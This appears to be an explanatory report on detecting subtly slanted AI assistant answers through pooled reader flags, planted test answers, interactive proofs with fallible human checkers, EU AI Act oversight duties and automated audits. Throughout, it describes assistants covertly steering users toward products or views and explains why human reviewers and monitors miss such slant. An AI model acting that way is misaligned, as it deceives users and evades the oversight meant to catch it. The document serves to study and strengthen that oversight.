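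A good reason for optimism is that a group of readers can detect a slant that hardly any of them could identify with confidence. Suppose an assistant favours gas boilers in every answer about home heating. Readers like the one above will flag about 22% of those answers, compared with 10% of the answers from an honest assistant. With about 140 independent ratings of each assistant, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if no reader was sure about any particular answer.

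Knowing which topics to check helps a great deal. If slanted answers make up 1% of everything the assistant writes and the researcher pools all topics, the flag rate rises only from 10% to 10.12%. Detecting that increase would take about a million ratings of each assistant.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such patterns in reports that arrive one at a time. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the system's users, and flags the group when it is clearly overrepresented in the reports. The threshold for flagging accounts for testing many groups and retesting them after every report.

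The method was tested on past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It identified men aged 18 to 29 as a harmed group after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and how large an excess it looked for. It would have raised the alarm between late February and late April 2021, before the studies that confirmed the pattern.

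The method needs an assumption about how readily people report harm. Suppose a group files 1.75 times its expected share of reports. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the population does, their true risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. Without such a limit, the group may just complain more. This is a serious problem when measuring political slant, because people object to answers they disagree with, including balanced ones. A baseline for answers about abortion would have to come from similar readers rating other answers about abortion.

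Slanted answers also lack some of the features that made the vaccine's side effect easier to detect. Myocarditis has symptoms that a doctor can diagnose, American health professionals must report certain reactions, and published cases had already suggested which condition to look for. A person who buys a boiler after a one-sided answer has no comparable symptom to report. Pooling reports can amplify a faint signal, but if nobody notices the slant, people will flag the assistant at the same rate as an honest one, however many take part.

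Some AI harms can be detected only through reports from the people affected, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Current rules make poor use of such reports. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that existing frameworks assess AI incidents one at a time, so they can miss harm that is serious only in total. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. European financial rules require firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would suit slanted answers, because a slant that is trivial in one answer about heating could shift a market if repeated in a million.

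### Why people miss rare faults

Real people would probably catch a smaller share of slanted answers when such answers are rare, unlike the hypothetical reader, who catches 22% however rare they are. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target in an image miss it more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

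One cause is a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target, which is how Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target and, as the title indicates, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention.

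Raising the threshold can be a sensible response. A reviewer who never flags anything judges 99% of the 10,000 answers correctly, while the hypothetical reader judges only 89% correctly. An employer who pays reviewers for accuracy, or complains about their false alarms, gives them a reason to approve everything. To avoid this, the employer would have to give much more weight to a missed slant than to a false alarm.

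The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their accuracy increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. All of this research used images, so the size of the effect for slanted text is unknown, but a reviewer of an assistant's answers is also looking for something that is almost never there.

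### Planting known faults

An organisation can test its reviewers by secretly mixing in answers it knows are slanted. If a reviewer flags 11 of 50 planted answers, the estimated hit rate is 22%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 35%. Nearly all the ordinary answers are sound, so the share of them that the reviewer flags is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. The two rates together give the reviewer's d′ on the job. A record of past flags is not enough to calculate it, because the record doesn't show which slanted answers the reviewer missed.

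The test is only as realistic as the planted answers. If they are as blatant as those from the first version of Smith and colleagues' assistant, the test will overstate how well reviewers detect subtle persuasion.

Planting may also keep reviewers alert, because it makes faults less rare. Adding 500 slanted answers to the 10,000 would raise their share from 1% to 5.7%. It is less certain whether this reduces misses enough to be worthwhile. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines planted targets as a remedy in visual search. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each scan. Planting is therefore easier to justify as a way to measure vigilance than as a substitute for a second reader.

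### A proof that allows for human mistakes

Most mathematical work on supervising AI assumes that whoever checks an answer makes no mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier questions the prover until there is enough evidence to accept the claim. In this paper, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

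The main example is a conference schedule. The organiser tests the model's claim that its schedule has no conflicts, using a list of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The review ends if a check fails, and each passed check adds evidence for the claim.

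Two bounds describe how a round can go wrong:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries out the check correctly. If the schedule has one conflict, a random pick misses it 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the model's reply.

A false claim then passes a round with probability of at most

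q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

When *c* is 0.9, q̄ is 0.991. Evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. For the organiser to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, the evidence must reach 1/0.05, or 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this 5% limit holds however the model adapts its replies.

In this example, reaching 20 takes 332 passed checks, far more than the 20 rounds that Zhang and colleagues assume the organiser can manage. Checking all 100 requirements twice would take fewer checks. Random checks are worthwhile only when each has a good chance of exposing an error.

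Human mistakes can also lead to the rejection of true claims, as when an organiser misreads a correct entry and rejects a good schedule. The guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is the product, over all the rounds, of *c* and the probability that the model replies adequately. Even if every reply is perfect, when *c* is 0.9 the guaranteed probability over 332 rounds is practically zero. To guarantee a sound schedule a 90% chance of acceptance, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake in every 2,800 checks.

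Small checks can work when each one is informative. Another of Zhang and colleagues' examples concerns whether a model has multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers) correctly. The person can repeat the entire multiplication, or use a short randomised test that exposes a wrong result at least half the time. They set limits of 5% for accepting a wrong result and 10% for rejecting a right one:

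| Method | Wrong results accepted, at most | Right results accepted, at least | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five short tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The full multiplication would be perfect if people never made mistakes. It falls short because, in the model, a person gets such a long calculation wrong about 6% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions, and the full multiplication would meet both limits too if it were half as mentally demanding.

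Zhang and colleagues tested language models rather than people. In their simulations, one model questioned another without using the checks or the threshold described above. As the questioner, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% to 9% of deliberately wrong answers to a set of difficult science questions. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the other model's wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval there was no evidence that an answer was right.

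The theory applies to claims that are definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements. It could still help with omissions if someone first writes down what a full answer should cover. For the choice between a boiler and a heat pump, the list might include installation cost, running cost, grants and the condition of the house. A reader can check the claim "The answer covers all four points" in a minute, and the boiler answer would fail. But whoever writes the list must know the subject and not take the list from the assistant. An answer can also mention every point and still emphasise only one side.

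### What European law expects of overseers

The most prominent legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment. An assistant that answers a householder's question about boilers would not normally be one of them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which developers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

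- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Because either person can block the match, the rule works like the "at least one flag" rule for readers. Two people with the hypothetical reader's abilities would together stop 39% of bad outputs and 19% of good ones, if their errors were independent.

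These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed several of the Act's main obligations. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

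The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, which does not ensure that people resist it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper describes this as a failure that the clause anticipates but cannot prevent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide a system and those that use it, and how hard a duty of awareness is to enforce. An inspector can check whether staff took a course on automation bias, but would need a test, such as planting errors, to find out whether they still catch mistakes.

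*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the clause into practical questions for companies, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the system offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction.

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain kinds of manipulation whether or not anyone is overseeing the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a practice breaks it only if it meets several conditions at once. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to substantially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, so that the person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

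The ban does not require proof that the company intended to manipulate anyone, and it can apply even when people are aware of the technique but cannot resist it. This fits the experiments in which people noticed an assistant's bias and still moved toward its position. But the ban requires significant harm, which probably excludes most of the slants studied in this field, such as steering a shopper toward one good novel instead of another. The ban also excludes lawful persuasion. It does not depend on anyone noticing the manipulation, but enforcing it may, because somebody has to suspect a violation before a regulator investigates.

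### Whether people can do what these duties assume

The best-known criticism of such duties predates the AI Act. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official also understands the system and weighs other information.

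Green argues that none of three requirements works reliably: human involvement, human discretion and meaningful oversight. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone rubber-stamp the machine's decisions. Officials with discretion often use it badly. For example, police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, and American judges frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants. Meaningful oversight is unreliable because explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training.

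Green also objects that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe, and shifts the blame for the system's mistakes from the people who chose it to the employee who failed to catch them. Green thinks an agency that expects its staff to overrule an algorithm constantly should improve the algorithm or stop using it. He would also require agencies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works and get approval through a democratic process before adopting an algorithm.

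One reply to this criticism is that the evidence is more mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism but describes tasks in which people and machines did better together. In one design, the system proposes a few answers that very likely include the right one, and the person chooses one. Green also mentions a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overruled many of an algorithm's errors. This reply works better for errors than for slant, because an assistant that selects the options can slant the whole set.

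Defenders of the AI Act can also point to its wording. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so may seem to require only that a person be involved. Article 14 requires effective oversight, which approval without scrutiny does not provide. This stricter standard answers Green's complaint about superficial compliance, but it does not give overseers an ability they lack. It could give regulators grounds to reject a system whose overseers fail a realistic test, which would come close to what Green proposes.

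Most of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that produce a score or a match. A language model's answer contains claims and reasons, which give an overseer more to check but also more that can persuade them. Whether oversight is worthwhile depends partly on what would be done without it. A reviewer who catches a fifth of an assistant's errors may usefully add to other safeguards, but is a poor reason to deploy an assistant that would be unacceptable without review.

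### Designs that rely less on noticing

Checking an answer's claims against their sources is a more definite task than deciding whether something seems wrong. A reader who compares a quotation with the original does not need to be naturally suspicious or know the subject well. This check can detect invented evidence and, if the reader looks at the surrounding text, quotations taken out of context. But it cannot reveal what an answer omits unless the reader also has a list of what the answer should cover.

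Comparing many answers can reveal omissions. Suppose 80% of an honest assistant's answers about heating mention running costs, but only 30% of a slanted assistant's do. An investigator who checked 20 answers from each would usually find the difference, though a person reading a single answer might see nothing odd. The same method could show whether an assistant began to recommend a product more often after the product's maker started paying. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, the chatbot tended to attach caveats to unsponsored books, a pattern that was hard for a shopper to see but clear in the pooled descriptions.

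The investigator still needs judgement to decide what to count and what to compare it with. If the comparison assistant has the same slant, comparing the two won't reveal it. This is a risk because the supposedly neutral chatbots in two of the political experiments were also slanted.

In an audit, specialists use software to examine an assistant's records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes monitoring systems that periodically review pooled logs and can find failures that checks on single conversations miss. If such a tool flagged 80% of slanted answers and 5% of sound ones, it would pass 80 slanted and 495 sound answers from the 10,000 to a specialist. The specialist would then read 575 answers instead of 10,000, and 14% of them would be slanted instead of 1%. That higher share should also weaken the prevalence effect.

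The tests by Smith and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues suggest that no tool this accurate exists yet for detecting subtle manipulation. The specialist also never sees the 20 slanted answers that the tool missed. Auditors who can read the instructions a business has given its assistant have an easier task, because they can look for a hidden goal directly. A slant that comes from training does not appear in those instructions, so auditors would still have to compare the assistant's answers with what a fair answer would contain.
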